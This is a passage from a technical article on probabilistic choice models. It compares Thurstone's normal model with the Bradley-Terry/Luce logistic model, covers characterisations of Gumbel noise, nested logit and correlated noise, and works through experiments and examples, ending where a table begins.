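When the two known probabilities are equal, the predictions differ by at most 1.3 percentage points, with the largest gap when both probabilities are about 0.8. An experimenter would need about 1,200 comparisons of A with C for this gap to equal two standard errors, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly.

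The data on Vienna students show how hard it is to tell the two models apart. In the data that Cattelan reports, with undecided students split evenly, London's share against Paris was 65.7 per cent and Paris's share against Stockholm was 71.9 per cent. From these two figures, the logistic model predicts a share of 83.1 per cent for London against Stockholm, and the normal model predicts 83.8. The actual share was 85.6 per cent, slightly closer to the normal prediction, but with 303 students its standard error is about two percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the two predictions.

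### What experiments have found

According to Yellott, Luce's 1959 monograph included a table showing that the Choice Axiom and Case V make virtually identical predictions for pairs. The table compared the two theories with each other, not with data.

Data have not distinguished the normal and logistic models either. In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins published many pair comparisons and a choice model of his own, and Yellott reports that Dawkins's model, the Choice Axiom and Case V all fit the comparisons very well. Dawkins's model predicts 0.92 for the third pair in the example above, which is further from the logistic prediction than the normal model's is. Because even that model fit well, the data had little chance of distinguishing the other two. Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that fitted Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are usually very similar, citing a 1992 paper by Hal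 Stern.

In 1967, Elizabeth Chambers and David Cox worked out how much data it takes to tell a logistic curve from a normal one. They considered experiments in which each subject receives one of three doses of a substance and either responds or does not. The share that responds rises with the dose along one of the two curves. At least three doses are needed to test the shape, because either curve can pass through any two points if its position and scale are free. Chambers and Cox calculated the power of a test of each curve against the other and used it to find a good spacing for the doses. With that spacing, the test still needed about 1,000 observations for "even modest sensitivity".

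A later study by Chen and Tsurumi (2010) reached a similar figure by a different method. It compared five criteria for choosing between the two models, as Giles (2016) describes in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*. None of the criteria reliably picked the right model when the two outcomes were about equally common. Two of them worked when one outcome was much more common, because such data contain more information about the tails, but only with samples of at least 1,000.

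One experiment did clearly favor one theory over another, but it tested a different pair of theories. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, Kornbrot (1978) asked two students to identify the loudness of tones. There were eight tones, half a decibel apart, and on each trial the student heard one and pressed a key from 1 to 8. This task is a category judgment rather than a choice between two options.

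The students earned ten points for each correct answer. In the neutral condition, they lost two points for an error in either direction. In the biased condition, they lost nine points for an overestimate and only one for an underestimate, which encouraged them to report lower numbers. Each student completed about 2,000 trials in the neutral condition. In the biased condition, one completed about 2,400 and the other about 3,200.

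In Kornbrot's Thurstone model, the response depends on where a noisy impression of loudness falls among the noisy boundaries separating the eight responses. Luce's model for this task instead multiplies a measure of similarity between tones by a bias towards each response. The table gives the chi-square statistic for each fit, which should be close to the degrees of freedom if the model is correct.

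| Student and condition | Degrees of freedom | Luce's category model | Thurstone, logistic | Thurstone, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.P., neutral | 30 | 56.9 | 36.7 | 40.4 |
| D.J., neutral | 21 | 52.6 | 29.1 | 31.6 |
| D.P., biased | 23 | 289.0 | 21.9 | 32.1 |
| D.J., biased | 20 | 245.5 | 19.6 | 15.5 |

The data reject Luce's category model, overwhelmingly in the biased condition, and are compatible with both Thurstone models. The logistic version fits slightly better in three of the four cases and the normal version in the other, and Kornbrot saw little reason to prefer either. The experiment therefore favours Thurstone's account of category judgment, but it is not evidence against logistic noise. It is also not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because Luce's model and the logistic Thurstone model are equivalent when there are only two tones and two responses.

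Kornbrot also cites a 1965 paper by Burke and Zinnes for the view that experiments cannot in practice distinguish the normal and logistic forms.

### Reasons for choosing one or the other

Hamilton and colleagues recall that a woman at a sports statistics conference asked Hamilton, then a PhD student, why anyone would choose Bradley-Terry over Thurstone's model. His vague answer about simplicity did not convince her. Since the two models fit so similarly, the better reasons for choosing one are the things it makes easy.

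The logistic formula needs only an exponential and a division, and its utilities translate directly into odds. The normal model's probability is an integral with no elementary formula. This mattered more before computers, but it still matters for choices among many options, where Luce's rule stays simple and the normal model requires an integral over several dimensions.

In the Bradley-Terry model, but not in any normal model, the options' win totals are also sufficient statistics. This means that once we know how often each pair met, the totals contain all the information in the data about the strengths. Hamilton and colleagues present a proof by Bühlmann and Huber that only the Bradley-Terry formula has this property.

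Suppose that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. Reversing all three results still leaves every option with one win. If the totals are sufficient, the ratio between the probabilities of these two sets of results cannot depend on the strengths. The ratio is one when all strengths are equal, so it must always be one:

P(A beats B) P(B beats C) P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) P(C beats B) P(A beats C)

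After rearranging, the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, which is the Bradley-Terry rule for the third pair. In the earlier example, both cycles have a probability of 3.8 per cent under the logistic model. Under the normal model, the first has a probability of 3.0 per cent and the reverse 3.8 per cent, so an analyst using that model needs to know who beat whom as well as the win totals.

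Among all sets of pair probabilities that match each option's actual number of wins, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the greatest entropy. Zorn argues that an analyst with no theory of the noise should therefore prefer the logistic model, since it adds the fewest assumptions. This argument doesn't extend to analysts who do have a theory of the noise, and Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce doubted that the maximum entropy principle applied to choice.

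In Thompson and Singh's account, normal noise comes from averaging many small stimuli, which is a more familiar idea than responding to the strongest one. Stern's *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* similarly treats a contest as a race to a set number of points. A race to one point gives the Bradley-Terry model, and Thurstone's model is the limit as the number of points needed to win grows. A long match made up of many small successes may therefore suit the normal model better.

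Normal noise also makes it easier to model similar options whose noise is correlated, because sums of jointly normal variables are normal even when the variables are correlated. For choices among three or more options, Giles considers this flexibility the normal model's main advantage and the heavier computation its main disadvantage.

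## Is the Gumbel distribution the only one that gives the Bradley-Terry model?

Many noise distributions give exactly the Bradley-Terry formula for choices between two options, so pair data cannot distinguish them. With three or more options, Gumbel noise is the only kind that gives Luce's rule in a Thurstone model, where each option gets independent noise from one common distribution.

### Pairs require a logistic difference

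Adams and Messick proved in 1957, as Yellott reports, that a Thurstone model agrees with the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs if and only if the noise difference is logistic. One half of this is the derivation already given. For the other half, let L(Δ) be the log-odds on the first option when the utility difference is Δ. Odds multiply in the Bradley-Terry model, so the log-odds of A against B and of B against C add up to those of A against C. Utility differences add in the same way, which gives

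L(x + y) = L(x) + L(y)

for all x and y. The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through the origin. The slope must be positive because better options win more often. Writing it as 1/γ gives the logistic curve σ(Δ/γ).

The theorem restricts only the difference between two noise terms. If the noise on each option is −ε instead of ε, where ε is a Gumbel variable, its long tail is on the left, so an option sometimes looks far worse than it is but hardly ever far better. The noise difference becomes ε₁ − ε₂ instead of ε₂ − ε₁, but both have the same symmetric logistic distribution, so every pair probability stays the same.

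In 1964 the statistician R. G. Laha constructed a less obvious solution. It is neither Gumbel nor reversed Gumbel, but the difference between two independent draws from it still follows a logistic distribution. Yellott did not reproduce the formula, which fills at least a page, and thought nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

A simpler example comes from the light bulbs, where a sum of independent exponential waits with means 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on led to the Gumbel distribution. Subtracting the wait with mean 1 instead of adding it gives noise with a different distribution. Its skewness is about −0.76, compared with 1.14 for the Gumbel and −1.14 for the reversed Gumbel. The difference between two options' noise terms is still logistic, because the subtraction only reverses the sign of the difference between their mean-1 waits, and that difference is symmetric around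 zero. Changing the signs of other waits gives infinitely many more examples.

Yellott also credits Laha with a result that would rule these examples out. According to this result, the Gumbel and its reverse are the only infinitely divisible distributions that have finite moments and make the difference between two independent draws logistic. A distribution is infinitely divisible if a variable that follows it can be split into a sum of any number of independent, identically distributed parts. But sums of exponential waits are infinitely divisible and have finite moments, so the result must need some further condition.

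### Why the difference hides the noise

A tool called the characteristic function shows what pair choices leave open. For a random quantity X it is

c(t) = E[exp(itX)]

where i is the square root of −1 and t can be any real number. The function determines the distribution of X completely. Each value c(t) is a complex number, which we can picture as an arrow with a length and an angle. The argument has four steps.

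1. When we add independent quantities, their characteristic functions multiply, so the lengths multiply and the angles add.
2. Changing the sign of X keeps every length and reverses every angle.
3. The noise difference is the sum of ε₂ and −ε₁, whose arrows have equal lengths and opposite angles. Its characteristic function is therefore the square of the length of c(t), and its angle is zero.
4. Pair choices depend only on this difference, so they determine the lengths and carry no information about the angles.

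For Gumbel noise with γ = 1, c(t) is Γ(1 − it), where Γ is the gamma function, and its squared length is πt/sinh(πt). Any noise distribution whose c(t) has the same length at every t gives the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs. Shifting a distribution adds an angle proportional to t, and reversing it flips the sign of every angle. Laha's example and the light-bulb example have other patterns of angles. Such examples take some work to find because most patterns of angles don't correspond to any probability distribution.

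Normal noise is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, both variables are normal, so no other noise can reproduce all of Case V's pair predictions. Yellott remarks that Thurstone seems to have taken this for granted in 1927.

### Three options reveal the angles

Option 1 wins against options 2 and 3 when ε₂ − ε₁ is below u₁ − u₂ and ε₃ − ε₁ is below u₁ − u₃. Choices at many different utilities therefore reveal the joint distribution of the two noise differences. Its characteristic function is

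c(s) c(t) c(−s − t)

If θ(t) is the angle of c(t), the angle of this product is θ(s) + θ(t) − θ(s + t), and these terms do not generally cancel.

Now suppose that some other noise distribution matches Gumbel noise in all choices from sets of two and three. The pair choices force its lengths to agree with the Gumbel's once the scales match. Let h(t) be the difference between the two distributions' angles at t. The three-option choices then require

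h(s) + h(t) = h(s + t)

This is the equation from Adams and Messick's theorem, so h(t) = bt for some constant b. Adding bt to the angle only shifts the distribution, so the other noise is also Gumbel. The reversed Gumbel fails the test because its angles differ from the Gumbel's by −2θ(t), which is not linear in t.

Yellott's Theorem 5 states that, among Thurstone models, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy the Choice Axiom when judges choose from every subset of a set of three or more options. The argument uses the phase of the noise's characteristic function, c(t), which is undefined wherever c(t) is zero. The Gumbel's characteristic function is never zero, so its phase is always defined.

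The economist Daniel McFadden had published a similar result in 1974. Yellott notes that it relies on an extra assumption, that the noise distribution is "translation complete", which holds if its characteristic function is never zero. Later summaries, such as *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014), often omit this condition. The omission is harmless for Thurstone models because Theorem 5 doesn't need to assume the condition. Any noise that gives the same pairwise choice probabilities as the Gumbel has a characteristic function with the same absolute value as the Gumbel's at every point, and that value is never zero.

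Independence, however, is essential. If a passing mood adds the same random amount to every option's perceived utility, the distribution of each utility changes but the order of the options doesn't, so the mood can't be inferred from the choices.

Yellott conjectured in 1977 that his result extends to all noise distributions, so that choices among three options always determine the type of noise. A year later he disproved this himself. Yellott (1978), in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, gives two noise densities:

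sinc²(x)(1 + cos 10πx) and sinc²(x)(1 + sin 10πx), where sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx)

Each characteristic function consists of three separate triangles, centred at −5, 0 and 5, and is zero elsewhere. The two functions have different angles on the outer triangles. The argument above fails in the gaps between triangles, because an arrow of length zero has no angle. When three values of t add up to zero and none falls in a gap, the differences in angle always cancel, so the two models agree on every choice from three options.

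The same calculation shows that these two models first give different choice probabilities when there are six options. Moving the outer triangles further from zero raises the number of options needed for the models to differ. They must still differ at some number, because Yellott had already proved that two Thurstone models that give the same probabilities for sets of every size have the same type of noise. The counterexample doesn't affect the Gumbel result, because with either density the difference between two independent draws isn't logistic.

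### A worked example

If three options have strengths 2, 1 and 1, the first beats either of the others in a pairwise comparison with probability 2/3, whether the noise is Gumbel or reversed Gumbel. When all three are compared at once, the first wins with probability 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 1/2 under Gumbel noise.

Reversed Gumbel noise also corresponds to a race, but one in which the last to arrive wins. The arrival time is exp(U/γ), an exponential waiting time whose mean is the option's strength. The three rates are therefore 1/2, 1 and 1. Option 1 arrives first, and so drops out, with probability 0.5/2.5 = 1/5. Otherwise one of its rivals drops out, and option 1 outlasts the other with probability 2/3. Its probability of being chosen is

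4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15

The next table adds normal noise, with the utilities set so that option 1 again beats each rival two times in three.

| Noise | Option 1 against one rival | Option 1, all three on offer | Each rival, all three on offer | Odds of option 1 against a given rival, all three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.00 to 1 |
| Normal | 0.667 | 0.516 | 0.242 | 2.13 to 1 |
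| Reversed Gumbel | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0.233 | 2.29 to 1 |

Only Gumbel noise keeps the odds at 2 to 1, as the Choice Axiom requires. The gap between 1/2 and 8/15 is so small that an experimenter would need about 900 choices for it to equal two standard errors.

### When the direction of the tail matters

The gap grows with the number of options. In *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, Carson, Sun and Sun (2024) give the example of shoppers choosing among five pairs of running shoes. All shoppers have the same utilities, and the noise, with γ = 1, represents how well each pair turns out to fit.

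| Utility of the shoes | Market share, Gumbel noise | Market share, reversed Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.50 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 9.1% |
| 1.50 | 26.5% | 29.4% |
| 2.00 | 43.7% | 52.7% |

Reversed Gumbel noise favours the best option because its right tail is short. The winning option usually has a high draw, and high draws from a reversed Gumbel distribution lie close together, so they seldom overturn a difference in utility. Gumbel noise occasionally produces a very large draw, which can make a poor option win.

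An analyst who assumes the wrong tail can misjudge the size of the noise. Carson and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with reversed Gumbel noise and fitted the usual Gumbel model. The estimates were right with two options, but the coefficients were too large by about 37 per cent with five options, 50 per cent with eight and 60 per cent with eleven. The ratios between coefficients stayed close to their true values, so the error looks like a smaller γ.

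In simulations with 500 people, the better-fitting model was usually the true one. When the noise was reversed Gumbel, comparing fit identified it correctly in 93 per cent of samples with five options and 99 per cent with eleven. When the noise was Gumbel, the figures were 88 and 97 per cent.

Carson and colleagues then compared the models on six samples of real choices. They report that reversed Gumbel noise fitted better than Gumbel noise in all six. In three of the samples, however, power plant managers chose how to reduce emissions, and the models attach the noise to cost, which the managers minimize. Utility is the negative of cost, so reversed Gumbel noise on cost is ordinary Gumbel noise on utility, which means that ordinary Gumbel noise on utility fitted better in those three samples. The table restates the log-likelihoods (closer to zero is better) with all noise attached to utility.

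| Sample | Options | Gumbel | Reversed Gumbel | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of going fishing | 4 | −1,215.1 | −1,213.2 | −1,218.9 |
| Vehicles | 6 | −7,394.6 | −7,388.8 | −7,389.5 |
| Brands of cracker | 4 | −3,347.6 | −3,347.1 | −3,344.5 |
| Deregulated power plants | up to 15 | −339.1 | −345.4 | −343.2 |
| Public power plants | up to 15 | −78.5 | −86.3 | −82.4 |
| Regulated power plants | up to 15 | −359.7 | −365.0 | −366.0 |

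Gumbel noise on utility fits best in all the plant samples, reversed Gumbel noise in two of the other samples, and normal noise for the crackers. The direction of the tail therefore seems to vary with the kind of choice. The comparison also depends on which attributes the analyst measured, because a skewed attribute left out of the model becomes part of the noise.

### Exponential, Weibull and Fréchet perceptions

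Hamilton and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from three distributions of perceived value other than the Gumbel and reversed Gumbel. In each case, the perceived value V is positive and the option with the larger V wins. The noise multiplies an option's value, so taking logarithms makes the noise additive and turns each case into a Thurstone model. Logarithms preserve order, so the same option still wins.

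| Distribution of V | Cumulative function | Strength | Distribution of ln V | Luce's rule for three or more options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − exp(−x/π) | π | Reversed Gumbel, γ = 1 | No |
| Weibull | 1 − exp(−(x/λ)^α) | λ^α | Reversed Gumbel, γ = 1/α | No |
| Fréchet | exp(−πx^(−α)) | π | Gumbel, γ = 1/α | Yes |

If V has a Fréchet distribution, ln V has a Gumbel distribution, because substituting x = exp(y) into the cumulative function of V gives exp(−π exp(−αy)), which is the Gumbel formula. If V has a Weibull distribution, the same substitution gives 1 − exp(−(exp(y)/λ)^α). The double exponential is now the probability that ln V exceeds y, so −ln V has a Gumbel distribution and ln V has a reversed Gumbel distribution.

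The exponential distribution can lead to two different models. If V is a waiting time and the shortest wins, we get the ordinary race, which gives Luce's rule. If V is a perceived value and the largest wins, we get a race won by the last arrival, which agrees with Luce's rule only for pairs.

### The strongest of many stimuli

Several distributions work for pairs, but extreme value theory offers a possible reason to favour the Gumbel. In Thompson and Singh's account, a sensation is the largest of many small stimuli. If the stimuli are independent and identically distributed, their suitably rescaled maximum can have only three kinds of limiting distribution. The limit is Gumbel for normal, lognormal, logistic and exponential stimuli, Fréchet for stimuli with much heavier tails, and a mirror-image Weibull for many kinds of stimuli with an upper bound.

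Hamilton and colleagues call the Weibull distribution a limit for maxima, but the version they integrate takes positive values and is a limit for minima. Either version gives the Bradley-Terry model for pairs. For larger sets, only the mirror-image version, which takes negative values, gives Luce's rule. If a utility V has that distribution, then −ln(−V) is a Gumbel variable.

The account assumes that judges respond to the strongest stimulus and that all options have the same scale. For n normal stimuli with standard deviation s, the scale γ of the maximum is roughly s/√(2 ln n). If one option's stimuli have twice the standard deviation of another's, its γ is twice as large and the logistic formula no longer follows.

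A variant of the account requires neither the limit nor a particular distribution. Suppose that every stimulus comes from the same continuous distribution, whether normal, uniform or any other, and that options differ only in how many stimuli they evoke. If option 1 evokes 20 and option 2 evokes 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the largest, so option 1 wins with probability 20/30. An option's Bradley-Terry strength is therefore its number of stimuli, and the argument works for any number of options. Hamilton and colleagues trace the general form of this idea, in which the strength need not be a whole number, to work by Lehmann in 1953 and Bradley in 1965.

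A maximum can also arise from the chooser's search. For instance, someone choosing a district to live in may compare the best home found in each, and the best home's utility is a maximum over many homes, whatever the noise on a single home. *The Structures of Random Utility Models* (Leonardi, 1982) shows that with enough alternatives, a very wide family of noise distributions leads approximately to Luce's rule. The paper concludes that observing Luce's rule therefore hardly justifies any inference about the underlying distribution.

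### Coffee, tea and milk

Yellott's argument for the Gumbel starts from a condition on choices. Suppose someone may take one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. Now replace each drink with k identical servings of it, and let the person take one again. If only the desirability of the drinks matters, the probability of choosing coffee should not depend on k. Yellott calls this condition "invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set".

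In a Thurstone model, each cup gets its own noise draw. The best-looking cup of coffee then has a perceived utility equal to the coffee's utility plus the largest of k draws. If one draw has the cumulative function F(x), the largest of k has F(x)ᵏ. For the probabilities to stay the same for every k and every set of drinks, Yellott shows that the largest draw must have the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a shift:

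F(x)ᵏ = F(x + bₖ)

where bₖ is a constant. Gumbel noise satisfies this equation, because

[exp(−exp(−x/γ))]ᵏ = exp(−exp(−(x − γ ln k)/γ))

The shift is γ ln k for every drink, so it cancels. Yellott proves that no other distribution satisfies the condition. The condition is weaker than the Choice Axiom, but it implies the axiom when combined with Thurstone's comparison process.

Other noise distributions fail because taking the largest of several draws changes the spread as well as the position. If two drinks have strengths 2 and 1, the better one wins with probability 2/3 when there is one cup of each. With reversed Gumbel noise, which corresponds to a race that the last arrival wins, two cups of each raise that probability to 11/15, or 0.733, and more cups raise it further, towards one. Bounded noise has the same problem, because with enough cups every drink's best noise draw is close to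 the upper limit, so the chooser almost always takes the drink with the highest utility before noise.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that each identical cup gets an independent draw. If the noise reflects a passing taste for coffee, or a fondness for coffee that an analyst cannot see, it applies to every cup of coffee alike. Extra cups then add no new draws, and the probabilities stay the same under any noise distribution, including the normal. The argument singles out the Gumbel only if each cup has its own noise, for example because the person misjudges each one separately. Even then, duplicating every drink equally is a special case, and duplicating just one has very different consequences.

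### Choosing the best and the worst

The lopsided shape of the Gumbel distribution also explains a puzzle that Luce found in 1959. Suppose a judge sometimes picks the best option from a set and sometimes the worst, choosing the largest perceived utility as best and the smallest as worst. It seems natural to require that the probability of calling A better than B equal the probability of calling B worse than A. Luce proved that no Thurstone model can meet this condition and also satisfy the Choice Axiom for both tasks, unless all options are equally likely.

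If ε is Gumbel, as the axiom requires for choosing the best option, then the axiom fails for choosing the worst. Choosing the smallest u + ε is the same as choosing the largest −u − ε, and −ε is reversed Gumbel, not Gumbel. For example, suppose three options have strengths 2, 1 and 1. Under the axiom, their strengths for being chosen as worst would be 1/2, 1 and 1, so the first option would be chosen as worst 1/5 of the time. Choosing the smallest u + ε gives 1/6 instead.

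Yellott resolves this by reversing the utilities but not the noise. To find the worst option, the judge picks the largest value of −u + ε, where ε is again Gumbel. Both tasks then satisfy the axiom, and the probability that option 1 is worst is 1/5. However, the judge can no longer use the same perceived utility for both tasks. The judge occasionally sees an option as far better than it is when looking for the best, and as far worse than it is when looking for the worst.

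The same conflict appears in rankings. With the same three strengths, a judge who ranks from the top by repeatedly applying the Choice Axiom produces the order 1, 2, 3 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. A judge who ranks from the bottom, with the reciprocal strengths, produces it with probability 2/5 × 2/3 = 0.267. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, reports finding no gap above 0.05 for three options in a computer search, and a gap that small would be practically impossible to detect in an experiment. He attributes the small gap to the Gumbel distribution being only mildly asymmetric. With symmetric noise, such as the normal, there is no gap.

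Yellott proves that if two Thurstone models agree on all choices from sets of up to n options, they also agree on all rankings of n options. Rankings therefore identify the noise no better than these choices do, even though three options have six possible orders and only three possible winners.

### Deriving the formula without noise

The Bradley-Terry formula also follows from arguments that involve no perceived utilities at all. One is the maximum entropy argument mentioned earlier. Let options i and j meet mᵢⱼ times, and let pᵢⱼ be the probability that i beats j. The entropy of all the results is

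−Σ mᵢⱼ [pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + (1 − pᵢⱼ) ln(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

where the sum runs over pairs. We maximize it on the condition that each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The standard method attaches a number ηᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each option's condition. Raising pᵢⱼ slightly changes the entropy at the rate mᵢⱼ ln((1 − pᵢⱼ)/pᵢⱼ), adds to option i's expected wins at the rate mᵢⱼ and takes away from option j's at the same rate. At the maximum these effects balance:

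ln((1 − pᵢⱼ)/pᵢⱼ) = ηᵢ − ηⱼ

The log-odds that i beats j are therefore ηⱼ − ηᵢ. Setting uᵢ = −ηᵢ gives the Bradley-Terry model with γ = 1. The utilities come from the conditions on the win totals, and the calculation does not involve a judge's impressions.

Hamilton and colleagues describe several other routes to the Bradley-Terry model. In 1983, for example, Thomas Jech proposed a way to compare two teams, A and C, that have played only a third team, B. His method counts a win for A if A beats B and B beats C, and a win for C if C beats B and B beats A. It ignores all other combinations. If A has a 0.8 probability of beating B, and B has the same probability of beating C, the two counted outcomes have probabilities of 0.64 and 0.04. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 in A's favor, the same odds that the Bradley-Terry model gives.

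The Bradley-Terry model can also be derived without comparing candidates directly, using tests that each candidate passes or fails. In the Rasch model, the odds that a candidate passes are exp(ability − difficulty). If exactly one of two candidates passes a test, the test's difficulty cancels, and the probability that it was the first candidate follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

A good fit to the Bradley-Terry formula is therefore not evidence of Gumbel noise, because pairwise data that match the formula are also compatible with reversed Gumbel noise, Laha's distribution and processes without any perceived utilities. If choices from larger sets match Luce's rule, that rules out the other Thurstone models, but not explanations outside that class.

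*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives one such explanation. It proves that the Choice Axiom is equivalent to two conditions together. First, the options a chooser is ever willing to pick from each set must fit a single consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Second, the chooser must break ties with probabilities that obey the ordinary rule for conditional probability. On this account, if someone picks each of three drinks at least occasionally, all three are tied for best. Someone who takes coffee half the time and tea and milk a quarter of the time each would have no preference among them, and the strengths 2, 1 and 1 would describe only how that person breaks ties.

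## What happens when the noise is correlated, unequal in size or pooled across people?

The Bradley-Terry derivation assumes that the noise terms on the two options are independent and have the same scale, and that all the choices come from one set of utilities. Correlated noise often changes only the formula's scale. Unequal scales give a different curve, as does pooling the choices of people with different utilities. Pooling can also produce cycles that no set of utilities reproduces.

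### Shared noise cancels

A passing mood that adds the same random amount to both options cancels out of the comparison. If the rest of the noise is independent Gumbel noise with a common scale, the Bradley-Terry formula holds with that scale, however much the mood varies. The total noise on each option is then generally not Gumbel. The nested logit model, which Daniel McFadden introduced in 1978, uses a joint distribution that makes it so. For two options, the total noise terms e₁ and e₂ satisfy

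P(e₁ ≤ x and e₂ ≤ y) = exp(−[exp(−x/(γλ)) + exp(−y/(γλ))]^λ)

The dissimilarity parameter λ satisfies 0 < λ ≤ 1. As y goes to infinity, the second exponential inside the brackets goes to 0 and the powers cancel, leaving exp(−exp(−x/γ)). Each option therefore has ordinary Gumbel noise of scale γ.

To find the odds, compare the density of option 1 winning with perceived utility x and the density of option 2 winning with the same perceived utility. Differentiating the joint function with respect to one argument or the other gives these densities. They differ only in the factor exp(−(x − uᵢ)/(γλ)), so their ratio is exp((u₁ − u₂)/(γλ)) at every x. Hence

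P(1 beats 2) = σ(Δ/(γλ))

Each noise term has scale γ, but the difference between them is logistic with scale γλ. Adding a suitable shared shock to independent Gumbel noise of scale γλ produces exactly this joint distribution, and the shock cancels in the difference. The independent part has λ² times the total variance, so the correlation between the two noise terms is 1 − λ².

The table applies this to options with utilities 3 and 1 and noise of scale 2 on each.

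| Dissimilarity λ | Correlation | Scale of the noise difference | Probability of the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.881 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.982 |

Pair data therefore cannot separate the scale from the correlation. Even when utility is measured in money, a chooser with γ = 2 and λ = 0.5 has the same pairwise choice probabilities as one with independent noise of scale 1.

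Even choices from larger sets cannot identify λ if all the options are equally correlated. *Multiple Choice*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, shows that extending the joint distribution to any number of options gives Luce's rule with every utility divided by λ. Dagsvik (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Qualitative Choice Behavior*, likewise concludes that Luce's rule is compatible with any correlation between zero and one, as long as it is the same for every pair.

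### The red bus and the blue bus

The Choice Axiom can give implausible forecasts when some options are more alike than others. Suppose half of a town's commuters choose the car and half the bus, and the bus company then paints some of its buses red and the rest blue. A commuter who dislikes buses dislikes both colours, so the natural forecast is 50 per cent for the car and 25 for each colour. Under the Choice Axiom, the odds of car against red bus must stay at 1 to 1, so each of the three options gets a third, and the car's share falls from a half to a third just because the buses were repainted.

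The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960. In Dagsvik's version, a third of consumers buy Coca-Cola and two thirds buy Fanta, and then a second Fanta appears in a bottle of another colour. Luce's rule cuts Coca-Cola's share from a third to a fifth, although the second Fanta offers Coca-Cola drinkers nothing new.

As with the cups of coffee, the answer depends on whether each bus has its own noise draw. Luce's rule assumes it does, so the second bus gets another chance to beat the car. A general dislike of buses, however, applies to both.

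Nested logit covers the cases in between by putting the two buses in a group, or nest, with their own λ, while the car's noise stays independent. If both buses have utility u, the better-looking one is below x with probability

exp(−2^λ exp(−(x − u)/γ))

This is a Gumbel distribution with scale γ, so against the car the two buses count as one option with 2^λ times the strength of a single bus. The next table gives the resulting shares.

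| Dissimilarity λ within the nest | Car's share against two buses | Coca-Cola's share against two Fantas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.261 |
| 0.25 | 0.457 | 0.296 |
| approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

Estimates from real choices suggest that such correlation can be strong. *Discrete choice models*, another textbook chapter, analyses the telephone plans that 428 households chose in 1984. Two of the five plans charged by use and three had a flat rate. The λ estimates for these two nests are 0.48 and 0.44, which imply correlations of about 0.77 and 0.81, and a likelihood ratio test clearly rejects independence.

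The analyst has to choose the nests, and the estimated correlations can be surprising. *Multiple Choice* groups car with air and train with bus for 2,779 business trips between Toronto and Montreal. It estimates λ at 0.24 for car and air, which implies a noise correlation of 0.94, but finds no positive correlation between train and bus.

Assuming independent Gumbel noise can change a forecast considerably. A model with this assumption, fitted to the Toronto data, predicts that cutting train times by a third would raise the train's share from 17 to 31 per cent. A normal model that lets both correlations and variances vary predicts a rise to 24 per cent.

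### When the noise depends on the pair

Unequal correlations also break the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs. In an example that Luce and Suppes attribute to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper then offers a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the plain bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony.

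Suppose a child is equally likely to choose a plain bicycle or a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle barely changes that choice, but the child will nearly always choose a bicycle with a bell over a plain one, because the utilities of the two bicycles share nearly all their noise. The Bradley-Terry model cannot describe these preferences. It assigns the plain bicycle and the pony equal strengths, so it predicts that the bicycle with the bell beats both equally often.

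He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that allows for this. The psychologist Henry Halff proposed it in 1976:

P(i beats j) = F((uᵢ − uⱼ)/d(i, j))

F is any increasing curve with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), and d(i, j) measures how different the two options are. If F is the logistic function, d(i, j) is a scale parameter specific to the pair. Nested logit with γ = 1 is a special case, in which d equals λ for two options in the same nest and 1 for options in different nests. Correlated normal noise is another special case, in which d is the standard deviation of the noise difference.

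The measure d must behave like a distance, which means that the direct route between two options is never longer than a detour through a third:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

This condition limits the choice patterns the model allows. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.8. Theories of choice differ on how likely A must then be to beat C.

| Condition | Probability that A beats C |
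|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate transitivity | above 0.6 |
| Strong transitivity | above 0.8 |
| Bradley-Terry model | exactly 0.857 |

A short argument connects the distance condition with moderate transitivity. Let m be the smaller of the ratios (u_A − u_B)/d(A, B) and (u_B − u_C)/d(B, C), and suppose that neither ratio is negative. Then u_A − u_B is at least m d(A, B), and u_B − u_C is at least m d(B, C). Adding these gives

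u_A − u_C ≥ m[d(A, B) + d(B, C)] ≥ m d(A, C)

Dividing by d(A, C) shows that the probability that A beats C is at least the smaller of the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C. He and Natenzon also prove the converse, which is harder. For any finite set of options, every moderately transitive set of pair probabilities fits the model for some utilities, distance and curve F.

Three experiments illustrate the theorem. In one, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. In another, 21 students chose between lotteries. In the third, female túngara frogs chose between recorded male calls. The last column of the table below gives the Bradley-Terry prediction for A against C.

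| Options A, B and C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
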